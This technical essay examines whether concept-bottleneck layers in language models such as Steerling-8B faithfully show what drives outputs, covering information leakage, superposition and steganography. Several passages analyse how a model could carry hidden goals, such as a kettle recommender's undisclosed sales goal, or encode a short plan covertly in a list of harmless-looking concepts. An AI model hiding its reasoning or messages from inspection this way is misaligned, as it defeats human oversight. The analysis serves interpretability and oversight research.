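A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why later layers can be a poor guide to earlier ones. Anything calculated from a set of numbers can contain less information about the original input than those numbers do, but never more. Let X be the prompt, Z all the hidden states at a middle layer, H all the hidden states at the last layer, and C the concept activations. Then

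I(X; C) ≤ I(X; H) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I(X; C), the mutual information, measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality applies to all positions taken together. At a single position, the hidden state can gain information about the prompt from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.

In the adding example, specifying one of the 10,000 pairs takes about 13.3 bits, but the sum provides only about 7.4. The vector for 85 does not show whether the model carried a 1, because 85 is the sum of both 47 + 38, which requires a carry, and 41 + 44, which does not. The digit-by-digit backbone had that information in a middle layer and used it, but the final layer no longer contains it.

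The inequality limits how much information later layers can contain, given the earlier ones, but it doesn't limit the earlier layers. If the concept layer had only one concept, "even number", and the output depended on nothing else, at most one bit of information about the pair would reach the output, but the backbone could still hold all 13.3 bits.

The inequality also measures information rather than computation. For example, the digits of a 300-digit number determine whether it is prime, but finding that yes-or-no answer takes a long calculation. A very narrow readable layer can therefore follow a very large computation.

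### When concepts can rebuild any hidden state

A concept layer without a residual term can limit what reaches the output, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose the output head receives only h̄ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a concept vector and each activation a lies between 0 and 1. The layer can still pass on every hidden state in a bounded set, shrunk by a common factor, if three conditions hold:

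- The concept vectors positively span the space, meaning that sums of positive multiples of them can reach every point.
- Any number of concepts can be active at once.
- The part of the network that calculates the activations is flexible enough to find the right ones.

For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers and the concepts are "sport" (1, 0), "cookery" (0, 1) and "law" (−1, −1). The hidden state (2, −1) equals 3 times "sport" plus 1 times "law". Sigmoid activations must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the layer first divides the coefficients by ten, giving 0.3, 0 and 0.1. It then adds 0.1 to each to avoid the 0, which doesn't change the weighted sum because the three concept vectors add up to zero. With activations of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, h̄ is (0.2, −0.1), a tenth of the original hidden state. An output head with weights ten times as large then produces the original logits.

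The same method works for every hidden state whose two entries lie between −3 and 3. For a larger bounded set, the layer needs only a smaller common factor. The method doesn't depend on the names, so the list would still show "sport", "cookery" and "law" even if the state (2, −1) represented a brand of kettle.

At least 4,097 vectors are necessary in 4,096 dimensions. Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts, and that many vectors pointing in random directions would almost certainly be enough. But trained vectors are not random and could leave parts of the space uncovered.

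Concept labels also make this kind of reconstruction harder. If a passage has nothing to do with sport, the concept loss pushes the "sport" activation towards zero. The loss doesn't do this to unlabelled concepts, and in the December 2025 design, which had no residual term, training pushed them to supply whatever the labels left out. The three conditions therefore describe what a concept layer could pass on, but how much a trained one does pass on has to be measured.

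A cap on the number of active concepts breaks the second condition. If only one of the three concepts can be active at a time, each output must be a multiple of that concept's vector. The closest the layer can get to either (2, −1) or (2, −0.5) is then (2, 0). If the second number recorded how confident the model was, the output head would no longer receive that information.

In this example, two active concepts are enough to reach any point. In general, the layer can reach every state only if the cap is at least as large as the number of dimensions. Steerling-8B's cap of 160 is far below its 4,096 dimensions. Any 160 vectors span at most a 160-dimensional subspace, and a finite number of these subspaces cannot fill the whole space, so without a residual term the layer could only approximate most hidden states. The actual model has a residual term that carries whatever the active concepts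 leave out, so the cap shortens the list of active concepts without limiting the output.

A cap can make a readable layer constrain the output, but it does not constrain what the backbone can compute. The backbone computes both (2, −1) and (2, −0.5) before the concept layer merges them. The difference between them could still affect later words through attention, which does not pass through the concept layer.

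### What training can change

The argument so far applies to a backbone that is already trained. But during training, the gradient passes through the concept layer and changes every layer before it. The Guide Labs team argues that interpretability constraints work best during pretraining, while the model is still forming its representations, and less well in finetuning, which has to restructure existing ones.

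This is the strongest reply on behalf of concept layers, and it concerns training pressure. It doesn't show that any computation is impossible. How far the pressure reaches depends on how gradients work. If L is the loss and w is one weight in the backbone, training adjusts w according to

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂w).

The first factor describes how the last hidden state should change. It depends on the hidden state and the training targets, so it is the same for the lookup table and the digit-by-digit sum. The second factor describes how w affects the hidden state, which differs between the two models. Both models have the same loss on every example, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. Training on this loss can make "addition" easier to detect in both models' hidden states, and the two models can reach such states in different ways.

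Something else, such as a penalty on large weights or a training set too big to memorise, has to favour one method. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that Nanda's network developed the general procedure only when training also encouraged simple, smooth functions.

Still, pressure on the final state can affect earlier layers in practice. The easiest way to make a labelled concept available at the end may be to represent it early and build on it. The bird classifiers relied less on background scenery when they had to predict named attributes, so their backbones must have extracted somewhat different information. A concept loss at the last layer acts on earlier representations only indirectly, but Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to match the Picbreeder networks' internal representations as well as their pictures. The new networks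 forgot less than conventionally trained ones, though more than the originals.

Training data can greatly change what a backbone computes even when the concept vocabulary stays the same. Guide Labs continued training Steerling-8B on several mixtures of text, using the same library of concepts each time. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.1% after training on a math-heavy mixture and fell to 8.6% after training on code alone. The concept list therefore did not determine the original 14.0% accuracy. All of these runs kept the residual term, so they can't show how a model with a strict bottleneck would have performed.

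### The value of a limited guarantee

One can also accept the many-to-one argument but question how much it matters, because people can use an exact account of the output without knowing how the backbone produced it. Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, makes this case in practical terms in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). In the essay's March 2026 revision, Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced those outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than finetuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved.

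A company reported this result about its own product, and more than a third of the harmful outputs remained. The effect is still substantial, and achieving it didn't require reverse-engineering the backbone.

The Guide Labs team adds that models with the same accuracy can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, and that explanations extracted after training can therefore contradict each other. To address this, the team fixes the concept library and the form of the sum before training. Two training runs may still produce very different backbones, but the explanations of their outputs will use the same vocabulary, which helps when comparing versions of a model.

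The reply is a successful defence of concept layers as tools for inspecting and editing outputs. It does not support the idea that the layer limits earlier computation, and the Guide Labs team does not claim that it does.

An exact account of a model's output can miss flaws in its internal representations, as an example from Adebayo's own essay shows. A transformer trained on taxi rides in Manhattan gives almost perfect directions, but its internal map of the city contains streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Adebayo presents this as a reason to build models that are interpretable from the start. Yet a concept layer attached to the end of the finished transformer could correctly show "driving directions" and "Manhattan" for every answer without making the map any more coherent.

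### Would a model compute what it cannot express?

Finally, training may not lead a model to compute something it can't express. If a strict concept layer removes a piece of information before the output head, that information can't improve the prediction at that position. Training then doesn't reward preserving it, and a penalty on large weights should gradually erase whatever produced it. On this view, limiting the output would eventually limit what the backbone computes, even though the backbone would remain capable of more.

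This is partly right, but the erasure can be incomplete. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, three circles of numbers were enough for 99.7% accuracy. Three other circles reached only 16.7% on their own and did not contribute significantly to the predictions, but they were still visible after training. The researchers suspect that these circles were useful early in training, before the network pruned them from its computation. The copied skull network also contains many more distinct internal patterns than the original needs to draw the same picture.

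A more serious difficulty is that a model can use information without expressing it. The digit-by-digit model never outputs the carried 1, and its last hidden state doesn't contain it, but without the carry its answer to 47 + 38 would be 75. Training therefore strongly favors preserving the carry, even under a strict bottleneck with no concept for it. Similarly, the kettle model's backbone can use its undisclosed sales goal to choose a brand and then discard the goal, because only the brand's name is needed for the output.

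## Do concept scores carry only what their labels say?

A strict concept layer lets the brand's name reach the output head only as a pattern of concept activations. Although the label "quality" either applies to a passage or doesn't, its activation can be 0.6 or 0.9, and the difference may depend on something other than quality. Researchers call this information leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. Because training rewards accurate recommendations, the "tumour grade" score may come to reflect spread as well. If it does, a doctor's correction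 to the grade would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

### A score of 0.6 and a score of 0.9

Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two bird species that both have red wings. It scores "red wing" at 0.6 for every photograph of the first species and at 0.9 for every photograph of the second. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept is 100% accurate, but its exact score also identifies the species.

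Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the right answer, c the true concept labels and ĉ the scores that the model computes. H is entropy, the uncertainty about y that remains once we know the quantities after the bar. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wing is red leaves one bit of uncertainty and also knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for two species. If each score went with its usual species only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

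These entropies are unknown for real data, so the researchers estimate the leakage by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true labels, and the other from the labels and the scores together. The estimate is the difference between their average errors, so its accuracy depends on how good the classifiers are. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the true amount, but it was sometimes negative, which leakage can't be.

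*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a simpler check. It compares a model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts, and counts any surplus as leakage. This check doesn't work for models with a side channel, because they can legitimately beat that predictor.

Parisini and colleagues use two scores, one for the extra information concepts carry about the answer and one for the extra information they carry about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both to four designs, with one training run each. On the first score, a standard concept bottleneck gets 0.0523, and an energy-based design, which rates how well images, concepts and answers fit together, gets 0.0017. The energy-based design is no purer, though. It scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, and the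 score measures only information in the concepts.

### Odd and even digits

The standard demonstration of leakage is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Earlier researchers had attributed leakage to training the concepts and the final task together, which favors concept scores that carry any information useful for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore trained the concept part first, without the task, and then froze it.

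The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both labels were therefore always "no", and a classifier using them could only guess. A second network given the two concept scores got 69% right. With odd and even digits equally common, that accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer, all of it leakage because the labels carried none.

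The scores are informative because each depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The score therefore varies with how much a digit resembles a 4, even among digits that are not 4s. In this dataset, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

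In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether concepts with no meaning would do the same. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of possible images and treated each one as a concept, true on one side and false on the other. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, and the digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
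|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The scores' advantage over the yes-or-no values grows from 3 points to 14. With 100 meaningless concepts, the scores come fairly close to the 99% that a similar network achieves from the pixels.

Giving a model a separate place for unlabelled information, as the unknown concepts do in Steerling-8B, does not necessarily prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the task was to say whether at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts allows at most 75% accuracy. A bottleneck trained on those two labels was more than 90% accurate, so its two scores had to contain information about the third concept. When the researchers added an unlabelled slot, it did not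 reliably pick up the third concept. The two labelled scores still partly predicted that concept, with an AUC of about 0.69, compared with about 0.75 without the slot and 0.5 for guessing.

Even in a model trained to decorrelate its internal dimensions, the researchers could predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions, including those assigned to other concepts.

### Would yes-or-no concepts stop the leak?

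The bird model with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 has soft concepts, meaning that it passes the graded scores to the final classifier. A model with hard concepts first rounds each score to 0 or 1. Rounding turns both 0.6 and 0.9 into 1, which removes the one bit of leaked information in that example.

Parisini and colleagues write that a hard model has no leakage by definition, provided that its final classifier learned from the true labels. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even hard concepts can carry more information than intended, citing the 78% accuracy in the middle column above. The two positions are compatible because the leakage formula compares scores with labels and does not test whether the labels make sense. The middle column uses the true labels, so its leakage is exactly zero by the formula, even though those labels mean nothing to a person and still reveal a good deal about the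 digit.

Hard concepts can also leak information through their errors. If a model wrongly answers "no red wing" more often for one species than for the other, its errors help to identify the species, and the formula counts that as leakage. A final classifier trained only on true labels can't learn to exploit these errors, which is why Parisini and colleagues attach their condition.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) relies on the same safeguard. During training, the part of the network after the concept layer receives only the true concept values, not the predicted ones, and the paper concludes that this makes leakage impossible. It is right that the later part cannot learn to use extra information in the scores. But the odd-and-even experiment shows that the scores can still contain such information, and any further training on predicted scores would let the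 later part learn to use it. Teacher forcing in Steerling-8B is a partial version of this safeguard and stops before training ends.

In some recent image classifiers, the choice of concepts has little effect on the answers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines designs that multiply an image's hidden state by one matrix to get concept scores, then multiply those scores by a second matrix to get the answer. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to a single matrix, so training can find much the same classifier whatever the concepts are called. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a task with 100 categories when the concept names were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law.

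Adding a non-linear step before the scores made the choice of concepts matter, and accuracy with random strings as concepts fell by about 25 points. The model would still be right more than half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Steerling-8B's concept layer includes non-linear steps, so it does not collapse in this simple way.

### All of a concept, and only that concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective. A concept loss rewards each score for containing all the information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a component of the network assigned to "red wing" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss, as long as the wing colour could be recovered from it.

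To remedy this, the minimal concept bottleneck penalizes everything in a component that the label doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, training pushes the component towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Both red-winged species are then meant to score about 3, and a gap like the one between 0.6 and 0.9 would be penalized. The model also adds random noise to each component, which masks small differences that remain. A setting called γ controls the strength of the penalty.

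To test this, the researchers took five image datasets with many known attributes and withheld some attributes from the concept list, so that they would know what was leaking. In MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, the task is to name the object's shape, and the withheld attribute is the object's horizontal position. In Shapes3D, the task is again to name the shape, and the withheld attributes are the floor and wall colours. In the other three datasets, the concepts are 64 of 143 attributes for CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), 12 groups of attributes for the bird photographs (with 15 withheld), and 20 of 85 attributes for AwA2 (animals).

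Leakage here means the share of uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the model's components remove, beyond what the true concept labels already reveal. The formula above instead concerns information about the answer.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strictest minimal bottleneck | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, strictest minimal bottleneck |
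|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the standard bottleneck retained most of the information beyond its labels that an ordinary network did. The strictest minimal bottleneck removed all of this information, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues do not count this as a failure, since the listed concepts don't determine an object's shape. Two other designs, which convert their scores to yes-or-no values before predicting the answer, reached only 24.2%, so the listed concepts alone appear to support an accuracy of about 25%. Nearly all the rest of the standard model's accuracy came from information that its labels did not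 describe.

Users could not have detected the extra information from concept accuracy. All the models identified the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy, and on the bird photographs the standard bottleneck and the strictest minimal one scored within half a point of each other.

Some of the leaked information was of no use to the model. The task doesn't depend on an object's vertical position in MPI3D or its orientation in Shapes3D, yet the standard bottleneck removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the first and 20.6% about the second. The minimal bottleneck brought both to zero at its weakest setting, so even a weak penalty can remove information that the task doesn't need.

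These numbers can miss leakage, because they track only the attributes that the researchers withheld. At the weakest setting on Shapes3D, leakage about the floor and wall colours was 2.5%, but the model named the shape correctly 100% of the time. The concepts alone support about 30% accuracy, so the components must have contained the shape itself. The formula based on the answer would have given a very high leakage score. The two kinds of measure also give conflicting results for the energy-based design. It scored 0.0017 in *Measuring What Matters*, but in these experiments the same type of model retained more about the withheld Shapes3D attributes (47.1%) than the ordinary network did.

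On CIFAR-10, whose images are far more varied than those of MPI3D, even the strictest penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. This is the most discouraging result for applying the remedy widely. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely for such data.

The penalty did make corrections more reliable. In standard bottlenecks, replacing several concept scores with their true values sometimes increased the error, presumably because it also removed leaked information that the final classifier was using. Minimal bottlenecks with a weak or medium penalty improved the most when a user corrected some of the concepts. On AwA2, where little information leaked, all the designs responded to corrections about equally well.

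### The case for keeping some leakage

A model that falls from 99.9% to 24.9% is not very useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. An animal classifier with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information reaches the answer by another route. For most practical tasks, then, the choice is between a model that leaks and a model that performs badly.

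On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unlabelled part of the representation to contain everything relevant to the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires the information about each concept to be in the component that a user would edit. A leak inside the "tumour grade" score defeats the purpose of localisation, because correcting the grade also disturbs the information about spread. If a separate component carried that information, the doctor could correct the grade without disturbing it.

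Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a loss that measures the model's error when the true values replace all its concept scores. The final classifier then has to learn to use corrected concepts together with the unlabelled part.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with hardly any leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 additional unlabelled components identified 73.3% and detected the 22 concepts almost exactly as well. The two models also used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five components with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. The average was 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. When the larger model was trained without the added loss, its average match with the non-leaky model fell to 2.0.

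This is a strong result against the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model. But a follow-up paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

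Correcting a wrong concept score can make a model's output worse, because the rest of the model may have adapted to the mistake. Suppose a model estimates a bird's weight as 100 grams if "large" is present, plus an unlabelled adjustment. For one large bird weighing 150 grams, the model wrongly scores "large" at 0, but training has set the adjustment to 150 grams, so the estimate is right. When a user corrects "large" to 1, the estimate rises to 250 grams.

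Users rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues studied the effect of partial corrections. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but 91.2% of the sequences at some point had a higher average error than with no correction. A further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases in error were mostly small, and they were more common where the concept list left out more relevant information, which is also where the case for leakage is strongest.

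Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow leakage only where people can see it. They first build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about hard concepts. If those concepts can't fully separate the classes in some group of cases, a second tree can split the group by exact scores, for instance by whether "thickness" is above a certain value. Each such split shows where the model uses leaked information, and the uncertainty it removes measures how much. This approach is attractive for a small classifier but hard to imagine for a language model with tens of thousands of concepts and possible next tokens.

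In this debate, "benign" refers mainly to editing. A leak counts as benign if it preserves accuracy and doesn't interfere with corrections, whatever the leaked information is about. The kettle model's sales goal could qualify, because if it helped determine the next word and sat in an unlabelled component, it would satisfy sufficiency and the named concepts would remain safe to edit. Espinosa Zarlenga responds to the general worry by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same list of concepts explains no more. That is reasonable for someone identifying birds, but less reassuring for someone who reads the list to find out whether anything else influenced the answer.

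### From image classifiers to language models

The same basic mechanism applies to Steerling-8B, because its known concepts are soft and the size of each activation directly affects the logits. In the earlier example, "ancient monuments" had an activation of 0.9 and added 3.6 to the logit for "Rome". At 0.6 it would have added 2.4. A reader would call the concept present in both cases, but the difference of 1.2 more than triples the odds of "Rome" against a token that the concept doesn't affect. Editing activations, as *Interpretability without actionability* does, would also overwrite anything that had leaked into them.

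Incomplete labels are also likely to be a bigger problem for text than for choosing among 200 bird species, because topic and tone labels omit much more of the information the model needs, and that information can leak into the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga makes a similar point about concept models built on large pretrained models, whose representations hold far more information than any list of concepts extracted from them.

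Other features of Steerling-8B should reduce leakage into the named concepts. Each concept has one fixed vector, so only its activation can vary with the input. Concept embedding models compute a new vector for each concept and each input, and in Almudévar and colleagues' tests on MPI3D they leaked more than an ordinary network (43.2%). Steerling-8B also has unknown concepts and a residual term to carry whatever the labels omit. A spare slot helped only a little in Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, but their network was tiny and trained without teacher forcing, so the result may understate the benefit in Steerling-8B.

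The leakage figures given so far come from images or artificial data. How much the known concepts in a large language model leak is still an open question. Madsen and colleagues report that known and unknown representations separate more cleanly as models grow, but a known activation could carry plenty of unlabelled information without the kind of overlap their metric detects. Sun and colleagues' adversarial training doesn't address leakage either, because it cleans the unlabelled layer and not the concepts.

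Applying the formula to Steerling-8B would be difficult because it requires the true value of c at each position, and the training labels apply only to whole chunks of text. Within a chunk labelled "cookery", the activation may rise at "simmer" and fall at "the", as a good concept detector's should. It may also vary for reasons unrelated to cookery, and the chunk's label would be the same in both cases.

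*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a narrower test, which takes the concepts least related to a task and compares how well their true labels and their predicted scores reveal the answer. For the kettle model, a tester could collect many recommendations with identical concept labels and train a classifier to guess the brand from the activations of the known concepts just before the model names the brand. If the classifier did better than it could from the labels alone, the activations would be leaking information. If it did no better, information about the brand could still be reaching the output through the unknown concepts or the residual term, so the tester would have to examine those too.

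## How much could a combination of harmless-looking concepts convey?

Leakage is usually an accident of training, but a model could in principle convey information through its choice of concepts. Every name on the list could be accurate and harmless while the combination stood for something that none of the names describes. The number of possible lists limits how much information a model could convey this way.

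Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts and uses at most 32 of them at each position, which allows about 2^364 different lists of concepts. Guide Labs also gives a limit of 16 in one table of pretraining settings. That limit would allow about 2^196 lists. A choice among N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits, which gives the following limits for a list and a single token.

| Choice | Possibilities | Bits |
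|---|---|---|
| One token from the vocabulary | 100,281 | 16.6 |
| One known concept | 33,732 | 15.0 |
| Two known concepts | 569 million | 29.1 |
| 16 known concepts | 2^196 | 196 |
| 32 known concepts | 2^364 | 364 |
| 128 unknown concepts | 2^1412 | 1,412 |

Two concept names are more than enough to identify any token. The table also doesn't include activation strength. If each of the 32 known activations could take four distinguishable levels, the list could carry another 64 bits.

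A list can therefore be easy to read and still carry a lot of information. Anyone can name the cards in a shuffled pack, but the pack can be in about 2^226 different orders. Similarly, a person may understand all 32 names without knowing why those 32 appeared rather than some other set.

The 364 bits in one list are enough to convey a short plan. In the Guide Labs team's training curves, Steerling-8B's error at predicting new text is around 3 nats per token, or a little over 4 bits. At that rate, a 50-token instruction contains roughly 200 bits.

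Most of those 2^364 lists would not look harmless, however. A kettle recommendation that activated "Mediterranean cuisine", "ranked-choice ballot counting" and "gradient descent optimization" would puzzle anyone who read the list. If only 200 concepts could plausibly accompany a kettle recommendation, choosing 32 of them would still allow about 2^123 lists. Real lists would vary less, because concepts such as "investing" and "risk" tend to appear together.

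The count also doesn't measure how much of this capacity a model uses. The 364 bits are an upper limit on what the list could distinguish. In normal operation, the list follows from the model's input text. Someone with the weights and that text could run the model and get the same list, so they would learn nothing new from being shown it.

### Storing more features than dimensions

The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, about an eighth of the number of known concepts. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that neural networks routinely use superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and experiments that followed.

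Suppose a hidden state has two numbers but has to store three features, "dog", "invoice" and "violin". At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so the three vectors are spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of its vector with the hidden state.

| Active features | Hidden state | Readings for dog, invoice, violin | With negatives set to zero |
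|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog, invoice | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the other two readings are false signals, or interference. They are negative, so setting negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. With two features active, both correct readings shrink by half. With all three active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

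How much a combination conveys also depends on how it is read. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear readout always misses at least half the variation in each.

Overlap also causes less interference in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/64, compared with −1/2 in the example. A network can exploit this, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which each neuron represents one concept.

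Later layers have to compute with these features, which is harder than storing them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) counts a layer as computing in superposition if it produces more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer network can do this when the task is to work out, for every pair of m yes-or-no features, whether both are true. The number of neurons it needs grows only as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100, though constants and logarithmic factors would raise the real number of neurons. The construction works even if the input features are themselves in superposition.

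In a deep network, interference would build up from layer to layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two ways to stop it. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct errors, which lets a network of width d imitate a sparse circuit about d^1.5 wide, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), apply a threshold after each stage and reach a capacity close to d², or nearly 17 million for the same d. Both figures again leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

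These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides some evidence that training can find them, at least in a toy setting. The network had fewer neurons than the task's 100 features. Training penalised the fourth power of each error, so a few large errors raised the loss more than many small ones. The network learned all 100 features about equally well. A baseline that handled half the features exactly and added a constant to its outputs for the others had about 26 times the loss. With fewer neurons than features, the trained network must have shared neurons among features.

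### Does the concept layer avoid superposition?

The Guide Labs team writes that its concept module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned vector, so nobody has to search for the directions after training. This is an advantage over methods that look for features in a finished model and may find different ones each time they run.

Concepts can have their own vectors and still share dimensions. At most 4,096 of the 33,732 known vectors can be perpendicular to each other, so many of them must overlap. The Guide Labs team describes superposition as "more learned directions than dimensions", which fits its own layer even though the directions are labeled. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can read the individual features back. The layer meets this condition more fully the better its concept heads detect their concepts.

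This overlap caused a problem when the Guide Labs team first tried to suppress a concept by subtracting its contribution from every logit. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this lowered the logits of tokens such as "ISBN" and "Publisher", as intended, but it also raised those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their vectors happened to point partly away from the concept's vector. The team fixed this by subtracting only from tokens that the concept promotes, which resembles setting negative readings to zero in the example with three features.

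Because concepts overlap, a hidden state may also have more than one correct list. The layer maps 33,732 known activations linearly to a sum of 4,096 numbers, so the changes to the activations that leave the sum the same fill a space of at least 33,732 − 4,096 = 29,636 dimensions. In the earlier example with "sport", "cookery" and "law", three activations produced two numbers, and the only such change was raising all three activations by the same amount. The 101,196 activations of the unknown concepts produce a sum that can vary in only 256 directions, so at least 100,940 dimensions of change have no effect on it.

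This argument assumes that any number of concepts can be slightly active, so Steerling-8B's cap on active concepts weakens it considerably. If two different lists of 32 known concepts gave the same sum, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 64 vectors that adds up to zero. That almost never happens with 64 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

Such a list would probably be easy to recover from the sum. If 32 random unit vectors all have activation 1, each reading has a typical error of about √32/64, or 0.09. A cutoff at 0.5 would then pick out the right 32 concepts in more than 99.9% of cases. The same cutoff would fail for the unknown concepts, because with 128 of them active in a space of 256 dimensions, the typical error is about 0.7.

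Trained vectors are not random, and the concept library deliberately includes both broad themes and narrow topics. Suppose the vectors for "investing", "risk" and "speculation" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (0.5, 0.5) could then be written as half "investing" plus half "risk", or as half "speculation". Both lists are short and sensible, but they would give a reader different impressions.

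Because the residual term supplies whatever the concepts leave out, any list of concepts, even an empty one, can accompany any hidden state. The model displays one particular list only because training on the labels led its concept heads to compute that one.

The channel is also limited because the heads calculate all their activations from the hidden state, so the lists that occur can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. If two different lists have the same sum, they produce the same logits, and only someone or something that read the lists themselves could use the difference.

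The named vectors apply only to the last hidden state. Earlier layers keep the overlapping features they learned in training, with no labels and no cap on their number. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* estimates that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, thousands of times the number of known concepts in Steerling-8B.

### What ordinary content can hide

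Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides its contents. In the standard example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. Their warden, Eve, reads everything they send and will move them to a high-security prison if she notices any sign of hidden content.

Christian Cachin gave this problem a statistical form in 1998. In the fuller version, Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats Eve's task as deciding between two explanations for what she sees. P_C is the probability distribution of ordinary content, and P_S is the distribution of content with something hidden in it. The system is ε-secure if

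D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)) ≤ ε,

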